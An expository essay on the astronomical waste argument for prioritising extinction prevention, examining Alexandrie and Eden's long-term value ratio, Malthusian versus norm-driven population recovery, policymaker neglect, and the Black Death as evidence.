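# Extinction risk, population models and the astronomical waste argument: should preventing extinction come first?

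## The astronomical waste argument and what it assumes about population

The astronomical waste argument is a case in moral philosophy for putting the prevention of human extinction ahead of almost every other cause. The future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, and extinction would keep all of them from living. Proponents conclude that a funder who cares equally about everyone, whenever they live, does more good by slightly lowering the chance of extinction than by curing disease or relieving poverty. Versions of this reasoning appear in published cost-effectiveness studies of asteroid detection, climate policy and pandemic preparedness.

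Many critics reject the argument on ethical grounds, but Alexandrie and Eden (2023) question its demography in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*. Extinction is unique in its long-run effects only if population eventually returns to its old path after every smaller catastrophe, and several standard population models do not predict this. Their working paper became *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, chapter 20 of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

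### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

The argument takes its name from *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), which begins with delay rather than extinction. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars now burning to support people with good lives, and each year nobody uses it, those lives do not happen. Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, which he says has about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars. If some 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10^23 people at a time. With lifetimes of about a century, that comes to more than 10^13 potential lives lost for every second of delay.

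Bostrom gets a much larger figure by allowing the people to be computer simulations. One star might power 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so the supercluster could run about 10^38 human lives per century, or roughly 10^29 per second. His argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, only on their being huge.

Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than settling space sooner, even though these estimates imply that settling one second earlier would be worth trillions of lives. Extinction would lose the whole future, while delay would lose only a small part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years and nothing we do is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades. He claims that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

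Bostrom does not show how he reaches "over 10 million" years, but the figure can be reconstructed. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce good lives at a steady rate for T years. A delay of d years then loses d/T of the total, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 1/100 of it. The two balance when d = T/100. If T is one billion years, the break-even delay is 10 million years. Bostrom has billions in mind, so "over 10 million" is correct on his assumptions. The number of people per star does not affect the result. A different calculation gives a similar answer. Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts (2 × 10^-8)% of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. At that rate it takes about 50 million years to lose one per cent.

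This calculation rests on some ethical assumptions. It uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, to compare a certain delay with a chance of extinction. It also assumes the total view, that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, regardless of when people live. And it sets the rate of pure time preference at zero, so that a life in a million years counts for as much as a similar life now. An economist can accept that and still discount future consumption, because richer people benefit less from an extra dollar. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Derek Parfit among the defenders of this impartiality about time. Bostrom thinks his conclusion would survive some weakening of these assumptions, including a degree of discounting.

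Bostrom writes about "existential risk", which covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. A war that permanently reduced the Earth's population to a hundredth of its size might well qualify, so the narrower word "extinction" is safer when comparing extinction with smaller disasters. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but most later writers use it to mean the loss from never expanding at all. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste* notes this difference and gives examples.

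### Parfit's three outcomes

On Bostrom's numbers, extinction would be an enormous loss, but it doesn't yet follow that it would be far worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The usual source for that further step is a passage in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He supposes that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believes that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater". He reasons that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the death of the last 1% would prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

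Parfit's ranking depends on birth rates, which he does not mention in this passage. In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war would leave 80 million. If each woman among the survivors and their descendants has three children, the population grows by nearly half every generation and is back at eight billion in a little over three centuries. Over a billion years, that dip would remove well under a millionth of all future lives, so Parfit's ranking holds by a wide margin.

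Now suppose that the survivors settle at replacement fertility, the number of births per woman, slightly above two, at which each generation is as large as the last. They stay at 80 million. Compared with a world that would have held steady at eight billion, the future has lost 99% of its people, and the death of the remaining 80 million would take only the last 1%. The gap between peace and the 99% war is then 99 times the gap that Parfit thought was larger. The common opinion he set out to correct comes out right, by his own way of counting. (Below replacement, where many richer countries now are, the survivors would dwindle instead.)

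The recovery assumption is that humanity eventually makes up any population loss short of extinction, so the long-run population is unchanged. It seems to be widespread. A contributor quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Irrecoverable collapse* observes that people who discuss these risks often assume humanity would rebound from a surviving 1%. Bostrom comes close to it in his 2013 paper, which suggests that civilisation would probably be rebuilt even after a complete collapse, and that anyone who disagrees needs to explain why recovery would not occur. But he is writing about technology and economic capability, and a society could in principle regain all of its old technology with a fraction of its old population.

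### How many future lives?

In 2013, Bostrom also gave a deliberately modest estimate that ignores space travel and digital minds. One billion people living on Earth for one billion years, at about a century per life, makes 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. With digital minds and wide settlement, his estimate rises to 10^52 lives. He says that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His inputs actually give 10^30 lives, ten billion times more. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because both figures are far larger than a billion lives.

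Alexandrie and Eden take their estimate from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), in which Greaves and MacAskill hold that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24. Greaves and MacAskill use six scenarios from Newberry, and in each one they multiply how long civilisation lasts by its carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can support.

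| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Carrying capacity (lives per century) | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

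The largest scenarios dominate the expected number of future lives. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 expected lives, so it hardly matters how the remaining credence is divided among smaller futures. Greaves and MacAskill recognise that some readers will distrust a case built on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they also give two lower estimates, 10^18 and a "restricted" 10^14 that excludes both space settlement and digital minds.

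Carrying capacity is only the maximum possible population, though, and people would have to want enough children to reach it. Bostrom likewise estimates how many people a star or a planet could support, not how many there would be. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge the problem in a footnote, where they mention the conjecture that world population will level off around 2100 and then decline indefinitely, however high the carrying capacity. They reply, in effect, that such possibilities make little difference to the expected number of future people, since even a 50% chance of no future people at all would only halve it.

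That reply seems right about the size of the expected future, but it doesn't address doubts about whether the population would recover. Someone may be confident that the future is enormous in expectation and still have no reason to think that 80 million survivors would grow back to eight billion.

### The argument in premises

Alexandrie and Eden, who call it the "long-run argument", restate the reasoning so that this doubt has a definite place. They limit it to what they call population-affecting interventions, meaning those that do good mainly by changing how many people live, as opposed to how well people live. Bed nets against malaria belong here, as does asteroid defence, but so do measures that save nobody's life, such as changing norms about family size or expanding the supply of natural resources. In paraphrase:

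- Premise 1: the value of a population-affecting intervention is roughly proportional to how much it raises expected long-run population.
- Premise 2: an extra philanthropic dollar for extinction risk reduction raises expected long-run population more than an extra dollar for any other population-affecting intervention.
- Conclusion: an extra dollar for extinction risk reduction is therefore worth more than an extra dollar for any of the others.

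Premise 1 rests on a version of the total view, on which value increases linearly with the number of good lives, and on the claim that most lives, in expectation, are in the far future and are good. Alexandrie and Eden grant all of this for the sake of argument.

Not everyone accepts the astronomical waste argument. On person-affecting views, which recognise duties only to people who exist or will exist, extinction is bad because of the lives it cuts short. Bostrom puts that loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive, which is terrible but comparable with world poverty or disease. Alexandrie and Eden also point to David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is a harm, and to Pettigrew (2022), who uses risk aversion to challenge the longtermist case in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

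They question premise 2, which follows from two empirical claims. The first is the recovery assumption. The second, which they call "priority of saving lives", is that the most cost-effective way to raise long-run population is an intervention that saves lives. If so, and if saving lives from anything short of extinction has no lasting effect on population, then preventing extinction must be the most cost-effective option.

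The argument depends on both claims. If the recovery claim is false, preventing a war that would kill half of humanity might keep the population higher for as long as there are people. If the claim about the priority of saving lives is false, then even if population always recovers, a measure such as permanently adding farmland could compete with preventing extinction.

The recovery assumption, as they state it, is stronger than it needs to be. Alexandrie, summarising the later chapter, says partial recovery is enough. For example, if a catastrophe killed 10% of people now and left the long-run population 5% lower, extinction would still do more lasting damage relative to its immediate toll. He and Eden express this comparison as a "long-term value ratio".

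### A smaller future, or a rival use of money

This objection is easily confused with an older one, the size challenge, which holds that the expected future is much smaller than 10^24 lives. To see how the size challenge would work, take Greaves and MacAskill's supposition that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction by pandemic this century by a relative one per cent. Each $100 then adds about 200 million lives if the future holds 10^24, 200 lives if it holds 10^18, and 0.02 of a life if it holds 10^14. Bed nets, at roughly $4,000 per life saved, save 0.025 of a life per $100, so they do more good than the health spending if the future holds only 10^14 lives. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that a billion habitable years does not by itself make the expected number of future people very large, but Wilkinson finds a reply by Richard Chappell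 persuasive.

Alexandrie and Eden instead raise a uniqueness challenge. They ask whether something else is worth as much per dollar as reducing extinction risk, without disputing what that reduction is worth. If averting some smaller catastrophe kept world population permanently 1% higher than it would otherwise have been, it would add 1% of all future lives, and the 10^24 would multiply this benefit exactly as it multiplies the benefit of averting extinction. So a supporter of the astronomical waste argument cannot answer this challenge merely by assuming a larger future population, which is the standard answer to most other objections.

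The bed-net comparison does not settle whether preventing extinction should come first either, because it compares the far-future benefits of preventing extinction with only the near-future benefits of nets. Greaves and MacAskill say that they leave out the long-run effects of saving lives with nets, and they allow that nets could turn out to be the best way of helping the far future, though they think it unlikely. This omission does not undermine their own thesis, that far-future effects matter most in our most important decisions. But to conclude further that preventing extinction comes first, one would have to include the long-run effects of nets in the comparison.

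## A ratio for comparing extinction risk with smaller catastrophes

The long-term value ratio is the percentage of all current and future lives that would be lost because of an event, divided by the percentage of current lives that would be lost. A catastrophe that kills 10% of the people alive today has a ratio of 1 if 10% of all current and future lives are lost as a result. If the population later makes up most of the loss, so that only 2% of all these lives are lost, the ratio is 0.2. If the population instead falls further behind the size it would otherwise have reached, and 20% are lost, the ratio is 2. Near-term extinction always has a ratio of 1, because both percentages are 100%.

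It is not obvious why a funder should care about this ratio, since it doesn't include prices or probabilities. A catastrophe with a ratio of 2 might be too expensive to prevent. Alexandrie and Eden address this by making an assumption about what governments have already done.

### How the ratio comes to measure value for money

In this model, policymakers care only about people alive now. U is the number of current lives relative to a world without catastrophe, where U_0 = 1. Several bad events could happen, and event i would reduce U to U_i, so an event that killed a quarter of the population would have U_i = 0.75. The probability of event i depends on m_i, the money policymakers spend on averting it, through a risk function C_i(m_i). Each extra dollar lowers the risk, but by less than the one before, because policymakers fund the best opportunities first.

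The policymakers divide a fixed budget among these events to make expected U as high as possible. An extra dollar on event i changes its probability by C_i'(m_i), the slope of the risk function, which is negative. The gain from that dollar is

C_i'(m_i)(U_i − U_0),

a positive number, because both factors are negative. If the gain were larger for pandemics than for nuclear war, policymakers could save more people by moving a dollar from nuclear war to pandemics. Every such move narrows the difference, since returns diminish, and they stop when

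C_i'(m_i)(U_i − U_0) = λ for every event i.

Here λ is what the last dollar achieves wherever they spend it, as a share of current lives.

Now add a funder who counts everyone, whenever they live, and whose budget is too small to change any of the slopes. W is the number of current and future lives, again relative to a world without catastrophe, so W_0 = 1. The funder's gain from a dollar on event i is C_i'(m_i)(W_i − W_0). The policymakers' condition implies that the slope equals λ/(U_i − U_0), and substituting this gives

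funder's gain = λ(W_i − W_0)/(U_i − U_0).

Since λ is the same for every event, we can rank events by the fraction alone, which is the long-term value ratio. Extinction leaves nobody alive now or later, so U_i and W_i are both 0 and the ratio is (0 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 1.

For example, suppose another $1 million would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 of them in expectation. If policymakers have balanced their budget between the two risks, another $1 million spent on the 10% catastrophe also saves 8,000 people in expectation. That catastrophe would kill a tenth as many people as extinction would, so the money must lower its probability by ten in a million.

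| Use of $1 million | Fall in probability | Share of all lives at stake | Expected gain in all lives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 millionth | 1 |
| 10% catastrophe, loss mostly made good | 10 in a million | 2% | 0.2 millionths | 0.2 |
| 10% catastrophe, loss never made good | 10 in a million | 10% | 1 millionth | 1 |
| 10% catastrophe, loss doubles | 10 in a million | 20% | 2 millionths | 2 |

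The smaller catastrophe has less at stake, but a dollar reduces its probability by more. These two differences cancel for current lives, so the comparison depends only on how long the damage from each event lasts. The funder doesn't need to know how likely each event is or how many people will live in the future.

### Why recovery favours extinction

Under the recovery assumption, any survivable event eliminates a smaller share of all lives than of current lives, so its ratio is below 1 and preventing extinction is the best use of money. The ratio depends on how quickly the population recovers and how much of history comes afterwards. Alexandrie and Eden note that it approaches zero as the generations after the recovery come to make up nearly the whole future.

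Suppose the population would otherwise have stayed constant for T years, and after the catastrophe it recovers at a steady pace over R years. The average shortfall during the recovery is half the initial drop, so the ratio is R/2T. With a recovery of three centuries and a future of a million years, the ratio is 0.00015, and a dollar spent against extinction does more than 6,000 times as much good as a dollar spent against the smaller catastrophe. With a future of only a thousand years, the ratio is 0.15. For the ratio to reach 0.2, the recovery would have to take up 40% of all remaining history. A ratio of 0.2 more naturally describes a population that regains most of what it lost but never the rest.

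(Alexandrie's online summary of the chapter has the direction reversed, with recovery putting the ratio above 1 and amplification putting it below. The paper has it the right way round, as the arithmetic above confirms.)

Whether a given shock fades, persists or grows depends on the fertility model. The ratio is only as reliable as the assumption that policymakers have balanced their spending.

### When policymakers neglect some risks

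The funder's gain per dollar is always the product of two things, whatever policymakers do:

current lives saved per dollar × long-term value ratio.

This follows from the definitions, because multiplying C_i'(m_i)(U_i − U_0) by the ratio gives C_i'(m_i)(W_i − W_0). Balanced spending makes C_i'(m_i)(U_i − U_0) equal for every risk, which is why Alexandrie and Eden can ignore it. If spending isn't balanced, the comparison has to include it.

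They do not work out this case, but their derivation extends to it easily. Suppose policymakers give averting event i only a fraction v of the weight that current lives alone would justify. Policymakers then stop spending on it when v × C_i'(m_i)(U_i − U_0) = λ. The last dollar spent on that event saves λ/v instead of λ, so the funder's gain is λ/v times the ratio.

If policymakers give extinction a fifth of its proper weight, its corrected score is 5, compared with 2 for a smaller catastrophe that they weight properly. But if they give both a fifth of their proper weight, the scores are 5 and 10, and the smaller catastrophe is still ahead by a factor of two. Underspending on disasters therefore strengthens the case for putting extinction first only if extinction is more neglected than the alternatives.

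v is not a share of spending, though it is easily mistaken for one. If the risk of an event were inversely proportional to what policymakers spent on it, giving the event a quarter of its proper weight would lead them to spend half as much as they should. A small budget also does not prove neglect, because there may be few measures worth funding.

The best evidence on the size of v in practice comes from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, another chapter of the same book. They consider spending under $400 billion over a decade on American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They judge that this would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by about half a percentage point. Valuing only the American lives saved, they find benefits of more than five times the cost on cautious assumptions,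 and more than twenty times the cost with the US government's main value for a statistical life and a lower discount rate.

If American agencies fund other lifesaving measures up to the point where benefits just cover costs, this implies v is at most a fifth for these catastrophes, and perhaps a twentieth. The estimate depends heavily on the figure of half a percentage point, which Shulman and Thornley do not derive from a model. With their more conservative figure of a tenth of a point, the benefits are $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost, and v is around 0.6.

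However, most of this neglect may concern disasters that leave survivors. Shulman and Thornley cite Toby Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century and a one in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. They also think the United States spends too little on preventing pandemics the size of COVID-19, which are far from extinction. They put the American cost of that pandemic at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. That is more than their pandemic measures would cost, and they think the measures would probably lower the risk by more than 0.2 points. So v seems to be below 1 for smaller catastrophes too.

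The usual explanations for neglect don't clearly single out extinction. The Australian Treasury's ministerial lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) points out that future people cannot vote or pay for their own protection. The framework already accounts for this because U leaves future people out. Their inability to vote or pay is the reason for having a ratio, so using it again to lower v would count it twice.

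The lecture also describes survival as a global public good, because each government benefits from what others spend and hopes they will pay. This lowers v for any worldwide disaster, not just extinction. Governments have as much reason to free-ride on preventing a pandemic that would kill a tenth of the people in every country as on preventing one that would kill everyone.

A better reason to expect special neglect is that extinction has no precedent, whereas agencies can count past pandemics and floods. According to the lecture, economists are also uncomfortable with events that have a tiny probability and an enormous scale, especially when the probability itself is uncertain. It seems plausible that v is lowest at the extreme end for this reason. But precedent doesn't guarantee attention. According to the same lecture, the world was underprepared for COVID-19 despite the warnings of SARS,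 H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika.

Neglect can also favour causes that have nothing to do with extinction. Counting everyone in the world, half a percentage point off the risk of five billion deaths saves 25 million lives in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $16,000 per life. Bed nets save a life for around $5,000, according to the estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that Alexandrie and Eden use. On these figures the world's governments neglect malaria more than they neglect the catastrophes on Shulman and Thornley's list, and a funder who corrects for neglect has to make the correction for malaria as well. (The two costs are not equally reliable. The one for nets rests on far better evidence, and the best measures on the list would be cheaper than its average.)

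The correction can also lower an intervention's score. Alexandrie and Eden allow that policymakers might be less short-sighted about events that destroy factories and cities as well as people. If voters' concern for property leads governments to weight war prevention 1.25 times as heavily as the death toll alone would justify, a score of 1 falls to 0.8.

### Policymakers who spend nothing, or who react

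The balancing condition assumes that policymakers spend something on every risk. If they spend nothing on a risk, it may be because even the first dollar would save fewer current lives than a dollar elsewhere. The first factor is then below λ, and the ratio gives only an upper limit on what the funder can achieve. Policymakers may also have overlooked the risk entirely, in which case v is zero and the ratio can't be calculated because it divides by v. In both cases the funder has to estimate directly what the first dollar would do.

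Alexandrie and Eden raise this problem for faster space settlement. If an intervention speeds up settlement but helps nobody alive today, the denominator of its ratio is zero. The ratio is then undefined, which does not mean that the intervention offers infinite value for money.

Shulman and Thornley mention refuges as a "pure longtermist good", something that does little for the present generation but improves humanity's long-run prospects. Suppose a refuge would bring 8,000 people through a disaster that killed everyone else. It would save a millionth of the current population, so a government that counts only current lives would have little reason to build it. If the survivors' descendants eventually refill the world, the refuge saves almost the entire future, and its ratio is about a million. If the population instead stays at 8,000, the refuge saves a millionth of the future, and its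 ratio is 1. Recovery therefore makes a refuge far more valuable, even though it makes preventing ordinary disasters look less valuable. Even a ratio of a million doesn't show that refuges are worth funding, because the cost per current life saved could be enormous.

Alexandrie and Eden set aside the possibility that policymakers react to the funder's giving, but it could matter a great deal. If a funder gives $1 million to pandemic preparedness, the last dollar spent there then saves fewer people than the last dollar spent on other risks, so attentive policymakers move some of their own money elsewhere. If they were already spending more than $1 million on pandemics, they can undo the gift completely. The result is the same as if the funder had given them the money to divide as they liked, so the funder's choice of cause makes no difference.

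In *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, Trammell (2024) starts from a classic result by Bergstrom and colleagues that people who fund public goods tend to end up supporting almost entirely separate sets of projects, even when their preferences are fairly similar. A funder who cares about the far future would then mainly support projects that policymakers neglect, and the ratio is least reliable for those projects.

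Trammell's own model concerns timing. Two funders with fixed budgets pay for the same public good and differ only in patience. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, while the patient one invests and takes over later. Suppose their budgets are equal, their discount rates are 4% and 1%, and utility is logarithmic, so that a given percentage increase in spending always adds the same benefit. Trammell's formulas put the handover after about 40 years if both funders commit to their plans at the same time. If the impatient funder moves first, it happens after about 27 years, because that funder can spend quickly, knowing that the other will pay later. Similarly, a patient philanthropist who gives today to something governments already fund may just be replacing some of the governments' spending.

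How much of this applies to real governments is uncertain. Trammell's funders observe each other's spending, while a health ministry probably doesn't rewrite its budget because of a $1 million grant. Displacement seems a more serious concern for large, visible donors than for small ones.

Alexandrie and Eden suggest that the worry is less pressing if the funder tries to persuade policymakers to reallocate their money. In their framework, persuading them to move a dollar from event j to event i is worth λ times the difference between the two events' ratios. If every catastrophe had a ratio of 1, moving money between extinction and anything else would gain nothing. Shulman and Thornley instead want longtermists to urge governments to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes, which they expect would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy built on concern for future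 generations. If governments did so consistently, v would move towards 1 and the uncorrected ratio would become a better guide.

### Spending that lowers several risks at once

The derivation also gives each event its own budget and its own risk function, which is hard to reconcile with how prevention works. Spending on pandemic preparedness pays for vaccines, protective equipment and early detection, which lower the chance of a mild pandemic, a severe one and one that kills everybody. Shulman and Thornley say the measures on their own list would also reduce the risk of catastrophes that kill fewer than five billion people. Policymakers therefore spend no separate amount m_i on the 10% pandemic, and the balancing condition cannot hold for each severity separately.

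The condition can still hold for pandemic spending as a whole. In that case the funder's gain is λ times a weighted average of the ratios at each severity, with each severity weighted by its share of the current lives the spending saves.

In an example with invented numbers, 90% of the current lives that general preparedness saves are saved from pandemics that kill a tenth of the population, and 10% from pandemics that would cause extinction. For a programme against the most dangerous pathogens, the split is 50-50. If the smaller pandemic scores 0.2 and the extinction pandemic scores 1, general preparedness scores 0.28 and the pathogen programme scores 0.6. If the smaller pandemic scores 2 instead, the programmes score 1.9 and 1.5. In both cases, the programmes rank in the same order as the pandemics they mainly address or, for the pathogen programme, address more than the other does, but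 the gap between the programmes is smaller than the gap between the pandemics.

This objection applies to extinction prevention as well as to general pandemic preparedness. Most pandemics are mild, so if mild pandemics have low ratios, general preparedness must have a low average ratio. Money meant for preventing extinction also prevents mild pandemics, which lowers its average too. The objection therefore makes it harder to show that preventing some smaller catastrophe is the better use of money, and equally hard to show that preventing extinction is.

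The effect of bundling depends on how much the ratios differ to begin with. If every severity scores 1, every average is 1 and bundling changes nothing. If the population recovers fully and quickly, the smaller pandemic scores almost zero and the two programmes score about 0.1 and 0.5, so a lead of thousands to one falls to five to one. A funder choosing between real programmes would then mostly need to know, for each one, what share of the current lives it saves would otherwise have been lost to extinction.

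## Population limited by resources or by social norms

Suppose a pandemic kills four billion of the world's eight billion people but leaves capital and natural resources intact. This is a pure population shock. Each survivor now has twice as much farmland and twice as many machines, so standard economic theory predicts higher wages and greater wealth per person. The pandemic's long-term value ratio depends almost entirely on whether richer survivors would have more children, which is much less clear.

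### A ceiling set by land

In the Malthusian model, a fixed supply of natural resources limits the population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) use a simple wage equation of this kind in *When Did Growth Begin?*, their study of the English economy from 1250 to 1870. The real wage is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α,

where L is the number of workers, Z is the amount of land and A is productivity. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how heavily production depends on land. If half the workers die, Z/L doubles and the wage rises by a factor of 2^α. With α at 0.5, that is a rise of 41%.

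The model also assumes that people have more children when they earn more. At some wage, W*, they have just enough children to replace themselves. Wages were at W* before the pandemic and are above it afterwards, so fertility exceeds replacement and the population grows. As it grows, there is less land per person and wages fall. Growth stops when wages reach W* again, which happens at the old population of eight billion.

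Malthus thought that W* had to be bare subsistence. Alexandrie and Eden use "Malthusian" more broadly, for any model in which a natural resource limits the population. W* could then be a comfortable income, if people want to replace themselves only when they are well off, so prosperity alone does not refute the model.

The recovery could be very slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that in pre-modern England, a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. A 41% rise is half a doubling in logarithmic terms, so it would add 1.5 to 3 points. If four billion survivors responded the same way, they would number about 4.1 billion ten years later.

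### What a slow recovery costs

Suppose the population recovers linearly over 200 years. The world then loses 50 baseline population-years to the pandemic. A baseline population-year is the total life-years the undisturbed population would have lived in one year. With eight billion people and 80-year lives, the loss equals five billion lives. The ratio, half the recovery time divided by the length of the future, is 0.01 over 10,000 years and 0.0001 over a million. The astronomical waste argument is strongest in this case.

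The recovery doesn't need to be fast, either. A more realistic recovery slows down as the population nears its ceiling, and economists describe its speed by a half-life, the time for half of the remaining shortfall to disappear. With a half-life of h years, the total loss is the same as if the whole initial shortfall lasted 1.44h years and then vanished. The ratio is therefore about 1.44h/T for a future of T years, as long as T is much larger than h. Bouscasse and colleagues cite two earlier estimates of the half-life for England, 107 years from Lee and Anderson and 431 years from Crafts and Mills. The last row of the table is an invented extreme case.

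| Recovery from the shock | Ratio over 10,000 years | Ratio over a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 200 years | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Half-life of 107 years | 0.015 | 0.00015 |
| Half-life of 431 years | 0.062 | 0.0006 |
| Half-life of 10,000 years | 0.72 | 0.014 |

The two English estimates differ by a factor of four, but both give low ratios. Over a million years, even the extreme case gives a low ratio. For someone who expects a very long future, the speed of recovery matters much less than whether anything makes the population recover and keeps doing so.

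### When norms fix family size

Some researchers think that births depend mainly on social norms about the ideal family, and only weakly on wages. Alexandrie and Eden call the pure version of this view the social determinants model. In this model, the four billion survivors earn more than before but have as many children per woman as they would have had anyway. If that number is at replacement level, there are still four billion people in a thousand years, and the ratio is 50/50, or 1. A shock that kills 10% of people reduces the total number of lives by 10%, and one that kills 99% reduces it by 99%, so the ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size. Preventing extinction is then as good a use of money as preventing smaller disasters.

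If norms in this model produce growth of 1% a year, four billion people grow back to eight billion after about 70 years, but without the pandemic there would have been sixteen billion by then. The ratio measures the gap between the two paths, which stays at 50%.

Alexandrie and Eden say that the loss lasts indefinitely, or at least until the social determinants of fertility change. But most such changes would not end the loss. If people come to want larger families, and would have done so without the pandemic too, the population rises by the same percentage in both cases and remains half of what it would have been. To close the gap, the catastrophe itself would have to change the norms, perhaps because governments or churches urged the survivors to have more children.

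Resource limits could also close the gap between the two populations. If both grow at 1% a year towards the same ceiling, the smaller one reaches it about 70 years after the larger one would have, and from then on the pandemic no longer affects population size. The ratio can therefore stay near 1 over a very long future only if norms keep the population below any such ceiling for most of that time.

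### Why land can compete with lifesaving

The recovery assumption holds in the Malthusian model, but the astronomical waste argument also needs the claim that saving lives is the most cost-effective way to raise long-run population. In this model that doesn't follow. Setting the wage equal to W* and solving for the number of workers gives

L* = Z × ((1 − α) × A/W*)^(1/α).

The long-run population, L*, is proportional to the amount of land. Killing half the workers doesn't change the amount of land, so L* stays the same. Permanently adding 10% more land raises L* by 10% for as long as land limits the population.

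Alexandrie and Eden use arable land as their example. If erosion permanently ruined a tenth of the world's farmland and the resulting famine killed a tenth of the world's people, the population would stay 10% lower and the ratio would be 1, the same as for extinction. Preventing the erosion would be as good a use of money as preventing extinction, even though this is the only model in which populations recover from ordinary disasters.

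The figure of 1 depends on how many people the famine kills. If it kills only 5% and the rest of the decline comes from lower birth rates, the ratio is close to 2. If it kills 20% and the population then grows back to its new ceiling, the ratio is about 0.5.

The loss also has to be permanent. If farmers can restore the soil over 200 years, the erosion is another temporary shock with a tiny ratio. Farmland also has to remain the resource that limits population, because if energy takes over that role, protecting fields no longer adds people. (The same reasoning applies to more exotic resources, such as the number of galaxies people can reach.) These conditions seem hard to meet over a million years. Many measures could protect farmland for a century, but it's hard to think of one that would still have an effect after ten thousand years. The example refutes the claim that lifesaving must come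 first in a Malthusian world, but it doesn't identify a programme that a funder could pay for.

Resource limits have changed a lot in the past. According to *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (2021), coal and imports from the New World relieved land-constrained economies as much as suddenly losing two-thirds of their population would have. Such a loss would triple the land available to each survivor. In the simple model above, tripling the land eventually triples the population.

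### Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death is the closest thing to a historical test of the Malthusian model on this scale. It reached Sicily in October 1347 and spread across Europe over the next five years. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) review the evidence in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*. The plague killed about 40% of Europe's population, with death rates ranging from 20–35% in the Low Countries, Central Europe and Portugal to around 55% in England. Because it left buildings, equipment and land intact, the plague was close to a pure population shock.

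In England, real wages first fell by about 20% in two years, while crops went unharvested and prices jumped. They then rose until the mid-15th century and declined as the population recovered, the pattern the Malthusian model predicts. Output per person rose less than wages did, perhaps because trade had shrunk along with the population. The wage records may exaggerate the gains, because they come from large building projects and large farms and don't show how many days people worked.

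Spain was an exception, with both wages and output per person falling for the rest of the 14th century. Jedwab and colleagues cite research describing Spain as a frontier economy, with few workers for its land. If land was already plentiful, survivors gained little from having more of it.

The population took much longer to respond than wages. In many parts of Europe it went on falling until about 1450, partly because the plague kept coming back. In *Pandemics and Cities*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) date the recovery of Europe's total population to 1600, two and a half centuries after the first outbreak.

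The English figures are the most useful because they cover wages as well as population. Bouscasse and colleagues find that England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and that by 1630 both population and real wages were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. They estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, so the population England could support had probably changed very little, and the return to the old level was a recovery rather than growth that would have happened anyway.

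Suppose England had half its people from 1348 until 1450 and then recovered steadily until 1630. It would have lost 96 baseline population-years, which gives a ratio of about 0.02 over a 10,000-year future.

Higher wages may not have caused all of this recovery. If later outbreaks killed fewer people, the population could have grown without any change in births. Social norms probably also played a part. In northwestern Europe, couples usually set up their own household when they married, and they married later when the population was pressing on resources. A two-year delay meant about one fewer child. Jedwab and colleagues report that in regions where several married couples shared a household, population pressure tended to raise fertility instead. So the Malthusian response, where it existed, seems to have worked through a particular marriage custom, and a society with different customs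 might not have shown it.

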